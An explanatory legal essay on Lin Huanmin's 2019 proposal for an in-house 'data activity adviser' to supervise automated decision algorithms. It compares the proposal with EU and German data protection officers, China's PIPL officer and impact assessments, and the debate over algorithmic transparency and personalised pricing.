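# Lin Huanmin's proposal for a data activity adviser to supervise automated decision algorithms

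## The 2019 article and the problem it addresses

An automated decision algorithm is a computer procedure that makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. Lenders use these algorithms to decide on credit, employers to screen applicants, and online shops to choose what each customer sees and pays. Their use has spread through many sectors in China. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, attributes the strain on existing law to the complexity of the models and the amount of data they take in.

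In 2019 the Chinese legal scholar Lin Huanmin published a proposal for controlling automated decision algorithms, 自动决策算法的法律规制：以数据活动顾问为核心的二元监管路径 (roughly, "Legal regulation of automated decision algorithms: a dual path of supervision centred on the data activity adviser"). It appeared in issue 3 of that year's *Science of Law* (法律科学), the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The adviser works inside the organisation that uses the algorithm, and "dual" most naturally means that public authorities supervise the algorithm too. Li Dan (2021) cites the article in *算法歧视消费者* ("Algorithmic discrimination against consumers") when proposing a similar post. Without the article's full text, the title and that citation are the only evidence of Lin's position, and neither includes Lin's reasoning.

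### Why the reasoning is hidden

Li's examples of the problem come from consumer pricing. On the travel site Ctrip, an account with past purchases showed a clearly higher price than an account with none for the same type of room in the same hotel. In 2018 Chinese media reported that frequent users of ride-hailing apps paid more than other people for the same route in the same type of car. According to Li, the software treats frequent use as a sign of loyalty, and the platform then charges loyal customers more. When the Beijing Consumers Association named several platforms in a 2019 report on the practice, Ctrip and others denied it and attributed the differences to promotions.

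A customer who suspects such treatment has little evidence to offer a court. Li describes a suit against the company behind the delivery platform Meituan, over two orders for the same goods from the same shop to the same address. The claimant alleged that the company used customer data to charge different people different prices. The appeal court pointed out that the orders were placed at different times, accepted that the company adjusts delivery fees to the volume of trade, and found no infringement. That explanation may well have been true, but the claimant had only the two orders to compare and could not test it.

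One legal barrier in such cases is trade secrecy, which protects a company that could describe its algorithm but prefers not to. In the best-known example, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime within two years. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to examine the algorithm. The state's supreme court disagreed, reasoning that the score was only one factor in the sentence, though it wanted judges to explain the factors they had weighed and to be wary of bias in the tool. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the AI algorithm black box"), reads the ruling as favouring the vendor's trade secrets, because the court required neither the code nor a plain-language explanation of how the program worked.

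The other barrier is technical, and would remain even if the company published everything it had. In older software, an engineer sets the formula that links the inputs to the result in advance. A machine learning system derives its own rules from data, and in deep learning the calculation passes through "hidden layers" between input and output that people cannot see into. Shen Weiwei, in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), also from 2019, gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. Its engineers, who were ordinary amateurs at the game, could not explain each of its moves. Shen remarks that if they could have, they might have been world champions themselves.

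The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A judge can order a company to hand over a secret, or a regulator can read it under a duty of confidence, but neither step makes an unintelligible model understandable.

### Consent, refusal and explanation

Consent is the oldest of the proposed remedies, and Li shows that it does little for consumers. Customers of the shopping platform Taobao must agree to the collection and use of their data before they can buy anything. Most agree because they want the service, without imagining what the company may later do with the data. By the time they suspect unfair treatment, they have formed a habit of using the platform, and they cannot stop personalised decisions without leaving. Li would replace this one-time consent with a right to opt out at any time, backed by a prominent notice before each personalised decision. This would be an improvement, but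 customers would learn only that a personalised decision was coming and would still have to guess whether it was worse for them.

The remedy in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, is refusal. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* ("The legitimacy and realisation of the right to refuse fully automated decisions"), describes the European scheme as a general ban with exceptions. On Wang's reading, the organisation has a duty to involve a human, and the individual should not have to claim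 this as a right. China had no equivalent when Lin wrote, but it enacted its own right to refuse in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

On a literal reading, the word "solely" excludes a decision from Article 22 if an official weighs a score together with other material, which is how the Wisconsin court described Loomis's sentence. How much weight the other material must carry is open to argument, and an organisation has an interest in arguing that a little is enough. The exception for explicit consent also raises the Taobao problem again. A person who successfully refuses an automated decision gets a human decision, but does not thereby learn why the algorithm decided as it did.

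A right to an explanation, if one exists, would fill that last gap. Recital 71 of the GDPR refers to a right to obtain an explanation of an automated decision and to challenge it, but the recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation and is not binding. Xu notes that some scholars infer a general right to an explanation from this passage, while others find the inference far-fetched. Zheng Yiting (2021), in *試析「一般資料保護規則」下自動化決策的解釋權爭議* ("The dispute over a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR"), largely agrees with the doubters. The operative articles do not expressly grant such a right, although a European Parliament document of 2020 appeared to favour one. Zheng adds that some algorithms are hard for humans to explain, and that nobody knows whether an explanation would protect the person who received it.

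Wischmeyer (2021), in *人工智能系统的规制* ("The regulation of AI systems"), a Chinese version of a 2018 German article, argues that an explanation given afterwards rarely makes a decision understandable. Wischmeyer would have the system give reasons when the decision is made, within a legal procedure in which the decider and the affected person can respond to each other. This is more demanding than the right the GDPR scholars dispute. It also assumes that the reasons given are the ones that actually produced the result, which is uncertain with a deep learning system.

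### The dispute over publishing the algorithm

Publication seems the most direct way to end secrecy, and by 2019 many Chinese scholars regarded transparency as the first principle for regulating algorithms. Two articles from late that year, neither of which cites Lin, disagreed with them.

Xu focuses mainly on robo-advisers, software that recommends investments, and takes the case for disclosing algorithms seriously. A robo-adviser can place the products that earn its owner the most where customers are most likely to pick them. If an algorithm denies people a loan, insurance or a tenancy, they cannot contest the result unless they learn the reason. But most customers cannot read code, and lenders keep credit-scoring formulas secret so that borrowers cannot inflate their scores. If investment firms had to publish their algorithms, they might all copy the most profitable one and then buy and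 sell together, which would deepen market swings.

Xu concludes that algorithms should generally not be disclosed, and that legislation should define the exceptions. These would be algorithms with a monopoly position, because people cannot go elsewhere, and publicly funded algorithms that provide a general public service, because taxpayers have a right to know. An algorithm that discriminates against a group need not be made public, but its victims should be able to bring it before a judge, and trade secrecy should be no defence there. Even where disclosure applies, the public would get only a description of the algorithm's assumptions and limits, its logic, its designer, its risks and any major changes to it. American guidance for robo-advisers follows this model. For instance, a firm might have to warn that its software may rebalance an account without regard to market conditions.

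Xu treats fairness as a separate requirement that applies whether or not anyone publishes anything, and most of the remaining proposals are meant to achieve it. Firms would file the logic and main parameters of their algorithms with a regulator, whose staff would have a strict duty of secrecy. China's asset management rules already required financial institutions to file this information. Robo-advisers would have to pass tests before entering the market, much as human advisers take qualifying exams. Xu is undecided on the right to an explanation but holds that designers owe one to public authorities.

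A few of Xu's examples concern people inside the firm. EU financial rules require investment firms to have compliance staff who understand algorithmic trading and have enough authority to challenge the colleagues who run it. Under Australian guidance, providers of automated advice should employ at least one person who understands the technology and its risks. These examples show that regulators in one industry had already given part of the task to firms' own employees, though Xu does not develop them into a general role for all users of algorithms.

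Shen goes further than Xu and questions whether transparency should be central at all. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose the source code, input data and results, and says it is often not feasible. If an airport published its procedure for picking passengers for extra screening, terrorists could plan around it. Google once published its search engine's ranking method, and operators of junk sites used it to push their pages up the results. In other cases, privacy and trade secrets prevent disclosure. Shen accepts that some algorithms, such as those in voting machines, could safely be public.

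Shen replies that even where disclosure is feasible, a transparent algorithm is not necessarily knowable. Judges and ordinary citizens lack the skill to read code. Large systems combine many modules, and even their engineers cannot fully predict how these interact. Machine learning systems keep changing, so the disclosed version is soon out of date. A company can also bury the important part under irrelevant material, so that the extra disclosure makes the algorithm harder to understand.

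Even people who can read the code may miss a fault. The Heartbleed security flaw sat in open-source software for two years before anyone noticed it. Publishing a rule also doesn't show affected people whether the authority applied it in their case. For example, a passenger whom officers pull aside at the airport cannot tell whether he or she was chosen by a fair random draw or on an officer's whim.

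Shen therefore prefers accountability after the event, on the model of American copyright law. When people began to share pirated music and films over peer-to-peer networks, the courts at first examined the technical design, in particular whether it involved a central server. By the *Grokster* case of 2005 they had dropped that question and asked whether the company had contributed to its users' infringement, so they could assign responsibility without working out how the software operated. Shen also argues that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm, and that machine learning keeps making it more expensive to understand an algorithm in advance.

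The argument against transparency as a cure-all is convincing, but the copyright analogy is weaker. A film studio can see that strangers are sharing its film, whereas a customer overcharged by a personalised price usually sees only the price. Accountability after the event requires someone to know that the event happened, and the Meituan claimant's case shows how hard that can be to establish from outside. Shen could answer that audit and testing also count as regulation after the event, as they do in Shen's scheme, but someone with access to the system would still have to carry them out.

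Later writers have mostly taken moderate positions. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024) argue in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* ("The dilemma of algorithmic transparency and paths for its regulation") that complete transparency is neither realistic nor reasonable, and that the useful aim is limited transparency suited to the setting. Zhang Qingbo (2025) proposes in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-law risks of digitally empowered government regulation and responses to them") that government bodies combine a right to refuse with disclosure, explanation and audit trails, so that they don't rely on any single remedy.

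### The case for a supervisor

Lin's title centers on a person, whereas much of the debate concerned rights for individuals or duties to publish. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) describes a similar split in the American literature, between individual rights and accountability to the public and other outsiders, and argues for having both. Lin's "dual" path differs in that both parts are forms of supervision.

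An argument for that choice can be reconstructed from the wider debate, though the premises below are not Lin's own words:

1. People subject to automated decisions often cannot tell that anything has gone wrong, so rights that they must invoke for themselves will go largely unused.
2. Opening the algorithm to everyone harms legitimate interests and informs few people.
3. A qualified person under a duty of confidence can examine the data and the code without either of those costs.
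4. Such a person is better placed inside the organisation than in a public authority.

Li's pricing cases support the first premise, and Xu and Shen make a good case for the second. A 2017 statement on algorithms by the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, supports the third. According to Shen, it allows an organisation to restrict disclosure about its training data to qualified and authorised individuals when publication would threaten privacy or trade secrets or risk letting people game the system. The fourth premise is the distinctive one and the least secure, because a regulator can also read a secret file in confidence, as Xu's filing scheme assumes, and is not paid by the company it examines. An insider, however, has daily access to a system that may change faster than any filing.

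Even if all four premises hold, they address trade secrecy better than technical opacity. An employee with full access to a deep learning model would find its hidden layers as opaque as an outsider would. But the employee can compare the model's inputs with its outputs, for example by running the same order through the system for a new customer and a loyal one. Li considers this comparison more useful to consumers than an explanation of the model's inner workings, and nobody has to understand the model to make it.

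## The data activity adviser and its German model

To run such a comparison, an employee needs access to the system and enough job security to report an unwelcome result. German law had long included a post meant to provide both. Under the Federal Data Protection Act of 1977, companies above a modest size had to appoint a data protection officer, who checks from inside the company whether it obeys data protection law. Li modelled a similar post on this officer, whom Li calls a 个人数据保护顾问, a "personal data protection adviser". Lin's term, 数据活动顾问, only changes "personal data protection" to "data activity", so Lin probably had the same model in mind.

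The arrangement was largely self-regulatory, according to *What will mandatory DPOs look like under the GDPR*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. German companies had reason to like it because they no longer had to file with the data protection authority every time they changed their processes.

### The officer in EU and German law

The GDPR extended the post of data protection officer to the whole EU in 2018. Article 37 requires public authorities to appoint an officer, except for courts acting in their judicial role. A company must appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic large-scale monitoring of people, or involve large-scale processing of criminal records or of sensitive data such as health records. Any other organisation may choose to appoint one, as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *Designation of the Data Protection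 Officer*.

Article 37 also lets member states go further, and Germany did so in section 38 of its Federal Data Protection Act. A company there must appoint an officer if at least 20 of its people regularly work with automated processing of personal data, which in practice can mean 20 people at computers. The threshold was ten when Lin's article appeared, and parliament doubled it later in 2019. The law firm Loschelder (2024) still gave it as 20 in August 2024. A company of any size must appoint an officer if it trades in personal data or if its processing requires an impact assessment. The 

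second condition is the important one for algorithms, because a lender with five employees that scores its applicants automatically will usually need an assessment, and therefore an officer.

Under Article 39, the officer advises the company and its staff on their legal duties, monitors compliance (including staff training and audits), advises on impact assessments, and cooperates with the supervisory authority, the public regulator for data protection, as its contact point. The officer does not run the company's data protection. *Data protection officers and other data protection related functions*, a guide from the German data protection association GDD, assigns the operational work to others. The company also keeps legal responsibility, as Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* explains.

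Article 38 protects the officer's position. The company must involve the officer early in every matter concerning personal data, and give the officer the necessary resources and access to the data and the processing. It may not dictate how the officer's tasks are performed, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and has a duty of confidentiality. People whose data the company holds may contact the officer directly. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and can have other duties as long as these create no conflict of interest.

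German law adds stronger protection against dismissal. Section 6 of the Federal Data Protection Act covers data protection officers in public bodies, and section 38 extends its main safeguards to companies that must appoint one. Such a company can remove its officer only for a reason serious enough to end a contract without notice. It needs an equally serious reason to end the officer's employment, both during the appointment and for a year afterwards. The officer must also keep complainants' identities confidential.

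For all this protection, neither law gives the officer the power to stop a project. Management can hear the advice and go ahead anyway.

### Impact assessment and prior consultation

The procedure closest to a review of algorithms is the data protection impact assessment in Article 35. A company must carry one out before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The article lists systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as such processing if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on it. This provision does not contain the word "solely", which narrows the right to refuse in Article 22, so a credit score can require an assessment even if a bank employee weighs it together with other material.

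The company must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. It must ask the officer for advice, and the officer monitors the assessment. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri examine these assessments, including their shortcomings, as a way to make algorithms accountable at an early stage.

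Xiao Junyong and Zhang Xueting (2022) compare the EU and Chinese procedures for impact assessment in *欧盟数据保护影响评估制度及其镜鉴* ("The EU's data protection impact assessment and its lessons"). They find that the Chinese procedure concentrated on the effects of a data leak, while the EU one concentrates on people's rights. An assessment limited to leaks would pass a pricing algorithm that overcharges loyal customers but keeps their data secure.

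Under Article 36, if the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce, the company must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, plus six more in complex cases. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it gives written advice and can use its other powers, including banning the processing.

This is the nearest thing in the GDPR to Lin's dual supervision, but the company decides whether the second stage begins. If it concludes that its own measures have dealt with the risk, it has no duty to consult anyone. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst considers some such discretion inevitable, because an assessment relies on expertise and information that only the system's builders have, and so the procedure needs the company's willing cooperation. An officer can make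 a dishonest assessment harder to write, since the officer has access to the facts and has to advise on it. But the officer's objection goes to management, and Article 36 does not require management to forward it.

### The German duty under revision

The model that Lin probably used may soon cover fewer companies. On 4 December 2025 the German chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to abolish the national duty for private companies to appoint a data protection officer and rely on Article 37 alone. BvD, the professional association of data protection officers, objected in its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) ("Statement on the deletion of the duty to appoint") that companies would keep all their other duties under data protection law, and that managers would have to buy legal advice to replace the officer's. In April 2026 BvD's *Aufsichtsbehörden und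 steigende Beschwerden* (2026) ("Supervisory authorities and rising complaints") added that complaints, reported data breaches and demand for advice were growing. The association represents people whose jobs depend on the duty, but its point about cost is reasonable, at least for companies that took the officer's advice seriously.

A year after the agreement, the Federal Interior Ministry was moving to delete the duty. The German data protection blog de lege data attacked the plan in *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* ("Cutting red tape by the back door", 2026) and accused the ministry of keeping quiet about the consequences.

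A large platform that tracks its customers would still need an officer under Article 37, but the lender with five employees might not, because its processing may not count as large-scale. Section 38 also extends the special dismissal protection to officers at private companies, so they would have only the GDPR's weaker protection unless parliament kept the stronger rule in some other form.

Outside supervision is changing too. A federal government paper that Ingo Dachwitz published in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026) ("Federal government wants to strip the states of power over data protection") would move supervision of businesses from the state authorities to the federal commissioner. A rival bill from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, would keep the federal structure and add binding rules on cooperation, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's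 August news item *Bundesrat will Bundesdatenschutzgesetz ändern* (2026).

### What Lin borrows and what Lin changes

Lin's proposal borrows most clearly from the German model by placing the post inside the company. Li, citing Lin, wants the company itself to create and fill the position, as German companies do with their data protection officers. The second half of Lin's scheme also has a German counterpart, because the German officer works alongside a public authority and deals with it on the company's behalf. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所), in *DPO 职位，你敢不敢？* ("The DPO post: do you dare?"), described the GDPR officer as a bridge between company and regulator.

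The main change seems to be what the adviser reviews. A data protection officer monitors compliance with data protection law. A company may collect purchase histories lawfully, tell customers about it, store the data safely, and then use it to charge loyal customers more. The officer might find little to object to, while an adviser on "data activity" could review the price itself. Lin plays down this difference, arguing that algorithms turn raw data of little value into something valuable, so the German officer is in substance already supervising algorithms. That goes too far, because the officer's mandate is limited to data protection law, and unfair pricing is often a matter for consumer or competition law. Lin also describes the German post as a full-time one in internet companies, but the duty applies in every industry and the officer may be part-time.

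Lin's title and Li's citation do not show which companies would have to appoint an adviser, whether the adviser could stop an algorithm, to whom the adviser would report, or when the public authority would step in. If Lin followed the German model closely, the adviser would have full access but no veto and would report to top management, and the regulator would be brought in when a serious risk remained.

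Two departures from that model, a veto for the adviser and a duty to report problems to the regulator, would each make a large difference. A veto would give the adviser real power, but an adviser who approves each algorithm becomes partly responsible for it and has a reason to defend it later. A duty to report would close the gap in Article 36, but engineers might stop telling the adviser about problems. A reporting duty limited to serious and unresolved risks seems the better addition, since it leaves the decision with the company and the enforcement with the state.

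### Auditors and experts in finance

An outside auditor examines a system at a particular time and leaves, whereas the adviser would be there when the company plans or changes the system. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes audits of algorithms, which include tests for bias and inspections by regulators, from impact assessments. The adviser's work would resemble both but be continuous. The adviser could also come from outside the payroll, since a contractor can serve as data protection officer. Some outside reviewers, however, have no tie to the company. Xu mentions a German non-profit, set up by technologists and journalists, that examines algorithms affecting public life. Such a group can publish its findings, but it depends on what it can observe or obtain from outside.

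EU and Australian financial rules require in-house experts who are closer to Lin's idea. According to Xu, compliance staff under the EU rules must be able to follow up automatic alerts, and under the Australian guidance, RG 255, firms should have someone who can review the automated advice and should check its quality regularly.

These experts have a narrower job than a data activity adviser, since they protect investors and orderly markets in one industry. The rules Xu cites mostly concern what they know and check. The German officer has a more general mandate and stronger protection from the employer, but a much less technical job description. A good adviser would need elements of both roles.

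### Liu Quan v. Sankuai as an illustration

Liu Quan's suit against Beijing Sankuai Technology, the company behind Meituan, shows what the adviser might add. Liu's two matching orders had different delivery fees. The appeal court attributed the difference to the time of ordering. The test below is an illustration and comes from neither Lin nor the judgment.

Because the orders were placed at different times, comparing them could not show whether the customer's own data had also affected the fee. An adviser with access to the system could separate the effect of timing from that of the customer's data. The adviser would first retrieve the records for both orders to see what information the pricing model received, then run each order again with the same time and order volume but a different customer profile.

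Suppose, with invented figures, that a new customer pays 3 yuan at a quiet time and 4 yuan at a busy one, while a frequent customer pays 3.50 and 4.50. Heavy demand adds 1 yuan for both, and being a frequent customer adds 0.50. The company's explanation in court would then be true but incomplete. If both customers paid 3 and 4 yuan, the explanation would be much stronger, though the adviser should also vary other details, such as the type of phone. Li reports complaints that owners of Apple phones paid more than other people, and a model could use the type of phone as a rough sign of wealth without using a category called "loyal". Comparing thousands of past orders would help find patterns that nobody thought to test.

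A company can repeat a fee calculation only if it has kept the records and the version of the model that it used. If it changes its model every week and keeps no copies, it cannot repeat the calculation a year later, when the case reaches court. The adviser might therefore be most useful before any dispute, by insisting that the company keep both.

Even after a clear result, a regulator would have to check that the records were complete and repeat at least part of the test, since a court has no reason to trust a company's employee on the point in dispute. It would also have to decide whether a difference of 0.50 yuan was unlawful and, if so, order a change or impose a penalty. A regulator can also compare companies, which no adviser can. In February 2026, for example, China's internet regulator pressed 19 platforms at a single meeting to fix the problems on a "negative list" of algorithm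 uses in lifestyle services (MLex, *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push*, 2026).

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for supervision by an adviser. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that a platform which expects to lose such a case will try to settle before judgment. It might offer five or ten air tickets to a customer who overpaid for one, and most people accept. The settlement benefits that customer, but the algorithm continues to overcharge others.

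The case also shows a weakness in the European rule on when an assessment is required. A delivery fee that is half a yuan too high hardly has a "similarly significant" effect on anyone, though the total over millions of orders may be large. If Lin's adviser could act only where Article 35 specifically requires an assessment, the adviser might never review Liu's complaint.

### A supervisor on the company's payroll

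The obvious objection to the adviser is that the company would be paying its own supervisor. German experience partly answers this objection, and two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show how.

Leistritz, a German engineering company, gave its data protection officer notice in July 2018, a few months after the appointment, because it wanted to outsource the work. The German courts considered the dismissal invalid, since a reorganisation was not a serious enough reason under German law. The GDPR itself prohibits only dismissal for performing the officer's tasks, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that member states could protect officers against other dismissals as well. The protection could not, however, keep in post an officer who lacked the necessary qualities or failed to do the job. The wider protection matters because an employer that wants to remove a troublesome officer can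 usually find another reason.

The *X-FAB Dresden* ruling of 2023 concerns conflicts of interest. The chipmaker's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The data protection commissioner of Thuringia asked for the officer's removal, and the company complied. The Court of Justice said that a conflict may exist if an officer's other duties involve determining the purposes and methods of data processing, and left the German courts to decide whether one existed in this case. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that the two roles were incompatible. According to Han Kun, a Chinese airline made its general counsel its data protection officer in May 2018, with full responsibility for data compliance. That appointment would deserve scrutiny under the same test, because a lawyer who helps to design the company's practices would be reviewing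 his or her own work.

Protection from dismissal does not stop management from giving the adviser too few staff, asking for advice too late, or ignoring it. Chinese experience with a comparable post supports this worry. Zhang Dongyang and Zhou Chenyu (2024) argue in *个人信息保护负责人履职困境和规制策略研究* ("The difficulties of personal information protection officers and strategies for regulation") that these officers depend too much on how the company organises itself and lack the power to decide. They propose that companies submit binding plans for the role to the regulator, which could then check whether the officer was able to supervise.

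That is the best reply to the objection, and it relies on the public half of dual supervision. The Thuringian commissioner did much the same in the X-FAB case by overseeing the choice of supervisor. The objection also applies to many outside auditors, since the company pays them too. It is a strong argument against relying on an adviser alone, but much weaker against an adviser whose records a regulator can demand and test.

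### Legal and technical skill

The other serious objection is that few people could do the job. Article 37 requires a data protection officer to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but not of statistics or programming. Supervising Meituan's pricing software, for example, would require knowing how to test the software as well as which price differences the law forbids. Li expects the adviser to have both professional skills and legal knowledge, but people who combine them are scarce and expensive.

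Finance has dealt with this partly by letting companies use more than one person. Australia's RG 255 allows a company to have one person who understands the algorithm and another who reviews its advice. Xu also describes an American rule, in force since January 2017, under which people who design or substantially change algorithms for trading shares must pass an exam and register as securities traders. The regulator wanted each firm to have at least one person who knew both the trading strategy and the code that carried it out. Lin's adviser could likewise head a small team, and a data protection officer could at least argue for hiring one under the GDPR's duty to provide resources.

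If the job is split, the lawyer may sign off on a test without understanding it. In the Meituan example, the lawyer would have to know enough to ask whether the engineer had kept the order volume constant, and the engineer would have to know that the type of phone might matter legally. Neither would need full expertise in both fields, and a large platform could afford this arrangement. It would be harder for a small lender that buys its scoring software from a vendor. The lender might share an adviser with other companies, as the GDPR already allows corporate groups to do with their data protection officers, but even a skilled adviser could not test a model that the vendor refused to open.

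## What Chinese scholars and Chinese law did with the idea

In the 2021 article on discrimination against consumers, published two years after Lin's, Li Dan proposed that internet companies of a certain size appoint an "algorithm adviser" (算法顾问), whose job would be narrower than that of Lin's adviser. Li left the exact size and any other conditions open. A footnote to the proposal cites Lin's article, but Li does not discuss it, so the citation does not show how closely the two proposals match.

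### Li Dan's algorithm adviser

One of the adviser's two main tasks would be to disclose where an algorithm's data came from, both during design and in use. Li proposes this because the data may already contain discrimination. If a market has treated some group badly, an algorithm trained on past transactions learns the pattern and repeats it, and its output then becomes training data for the next version. An official who knows the sources can check whether the company collected and used the data properly.

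The other task is to explain the algorithm. Li thinks that officials could not work out all of its rules from the data alone, so the adviser would have to explain both the general procedure and particular results. Li does not say how. An Jincheng (2023) describes some suitable techniques in *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"). One is the counterfactual explanation, which can be found, for example, by slightly changing the details of a rejected credit card application and checking whether the software now accepts it. Another technique scores how much each input contributed to the result. An Jincheng concludes that the "black box" objection belongs to an earlier stage of the technology. That is somewhat optimistic, because these methods approximate a complex model's behaviour without revealing its full calculation. This limitation matters less in an investigation of prices.

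To protect technology and intellectual property, Li would let the adviser give this information only to enforcement bodies. This addresses the concern about trade secrets from the 2019 debate, but it keeps the information from the public and the people affected. An recalls media reports that Meituan's software for predicting delivery times put too much pressure on riders and endangered road safety. An thinks it would have been hard to hold the company legally liable, but Meituan disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its public image. An adviser who reported only to officials would not have created that public pressure. An also points out that borrowers who do not know how a bank's software judged them cannot change anything before they apply again.

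Along with this restriction, Li changes the role itself. Li describes the German officer as someone who reviews whether data activities comply with the law and discloses information about them. Li's Chinese version keeps the disclosure but drops most of the review. The algorithm adviser gives officials material and helps them understand it, while other people decide whether the algorithm is acceptable. Lin's title, by contrast, puts the adviser at the centre of supervision. Li's adviser would be less exposed than an employee who has to judge the employer, but management could still pressure the adviser into misleading officials. Li proposes no protection from dismissal and no direct line to top management.

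Li also adds more supervisors. Lin's proposal has two paths, while Li's has four measures involving consumers, companies, industry associations and public authorities. Consumers could opt out of personalised decisions. The associations would examine an algorithm's design before release and check its results periodically. Li takes this kind of review from American ideas about independent audits, under which companies must record their models, data and decisions.

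The authorities would step in if discrimination occurred anyway. Besides fines and bans, Li wants them to use formal talks with companies, as they did when they told the news apps Toutiao and Phoenix News to give quality more weight in their recommendations. They would also identify the people who control the algorithm. Li's example is Google, which placed its own shopping service prominently in its search results and attributed the ranking to the algorithm.

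Li expects the associations to be more expert, quicker and cheaper than officials. But an industry association normally depends on the companies it would review, so the objection to a supervisor on the company's payroll applies to it too. Li partly answers this objection by having the regulator join regular reviews and publish the results.

### Whether the German officer supervises algorithms

Li justifies the move from data to algorithms by claiming that the German officer already supervises algorithms in substance. The claim is Li's own, and Li's footnote cites Lin only for the proposal that follows.

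The claim holds only where the algorithm uses personal data. Suppose a delivery platform raises every customer's fee by the same amount when orders are high. The pricing formula uses no information about individual customers, so the officer has little to review, even if the increase is excessive. If the platform adds each customer's purchase history to the formula, the officer can ask whether that use is lawful and fair, since fairness is one of the GDPR's basic principles.

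Li is therefore right about personalised pricing, the main subject of the article, though only as far as data protection law goes.

Li's claim became more accurate in China a few months later, because the legislature put a rule about prices in the data protection law itself.

### The officer in Chinese law

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to make the process transparent and the results fair. It also prohibits unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade. The law firm Han Kun (2021), in *聚光灯下的新篇章* ("A new chapter in the spotlight"), noted that the final text singled out price discrimination based on customer data. Article 24 has neither of the limits Li had complained about in earlier rules: the Anti-Monopoly Law reached only companies with a dominant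 market position, and a 2020 rule against the practice covered only online travel.

The role in Chinese law closest to a data activity adviser is the personal information protection officer (个人信息保护负责人). Article 52 of the PIPL requires companies that handle personal information above a certain quantity to appoint one, who supervises the processing and the measures that protect the information. Since an unreasonable personalised price now breaches the PIPL, this supervision should cover such prices.

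The threshold is one million people, a figure confirmed by audit rules in force since 1 May 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China's DPO Reporting Requirement Now in Effect*. On 18 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened an online system where companies above the threshold must register their officer's details. A lender with five employees will rarely have data on a million people, so it would usually need an officer in Germany but not in China.

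Chinese law keeps the duty to assess impact separate. Under Article 55 of the PIPL, a company of any size must assess the impact before it uses personal information for automated decisions. Unlike the GDPR, the PIPL does not require these decisions to have a significant effect, so even a small personalised difference in a delivery fee would call for an assessment. The company must consider the effect on people's rights as well as security risks, and keep the report for at least three years. The report would help in a case like Liu Quan's, where an investigator might need to know how the company had planned to use customer data.

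The Chinese assessment is weaker in other respects. The PIPL does not require the company to ask its officer for advice, or to consult the regulator when a high risk remains. Guodong Du points out in China Justice Observer that the law also leaves open how much of their algorithm assessments companies must publish, if any. A small lender could write its report without any specialist supervisor and do nothing more with it unless a regulator asked for it.

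Article 54 also requires regular compliance audits. The 2025 audit rules make the officer responsible for these audits in companies above the threshold. The guidelines attached to the rules list automated decisions and unreasonable price differences as points to check. Another point is whether the officer can comment before major decisions and can stop processing that breaks the rules, a power German officers lack. But an item on an audit checklist is a weak basis for a veto, particularly when the officer runs the audit of their own powers.

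The larger difference from the German model is in the officer's independence, since the PIPL does not prohibit management from instructing officers or dismissing those who cause trouble. Article 66 nevertheless allows fines of up to one million yuan for people directly responsible for serious violations. Zhang Dongyang and Zhou Chenyu, who doubt that these officers have enough power to do their job, argue that an officer's liability should depend on how much authority the officer actually had and whether the officer tried every feasible way to prevent the violation. Their rule would give officers a good reason to put objections in writing. Without it, an officer with little authority might prefer not to look closely for violations.

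The law covers more kinds of organization than Li's proposal, whose adviser is only for internet companies. Wang (2026), in *China*, argues that Article 24 also binds government bodies. Article 33 applies the PIPL to state organs unless the law has special provisions for them, and it has none for their automated decisions. By the same reasoning, a government body with data on enough people would also need an officer under Article 52, although Wang discusses only the duties of transparency and fairness.

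### Supervision from outside the company

The public half of Lin's scheme has several counterparts. The internet regulator and three other departments issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules cover software that pushes, ranks or filters content, or assigns work to drivers and couriers. Providers must regularly review their algorithms and may not use customers' habits to set unreasonably different prices. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also file basic information about the algorithm with the regulator, including a self-assessment. This is a simple form of dual supervision, with a company review and a state check, but the rules do not make a named, independent person responsible for the review. The filing criterion also leaves out many important decisions, such as those made by a bank's credit-scoring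 model, which has little to do with public opinion.

The same rules let users turn recommendations off. A commentary that the American think tank CSIS translated drew attention to this option and called the rules the first in the world to regulate specific algorithms. According to An, the draft required providers to make their rules for ranking and display more transparent, but the final text of December 2021 only "encourages" them to do so. An takes the change as a sign that the legislators had doubts about requiring transparency. Li's plan to have an adviser explain the algorithm to officials would have avoided some of the difficulty, because it does not involve publication.

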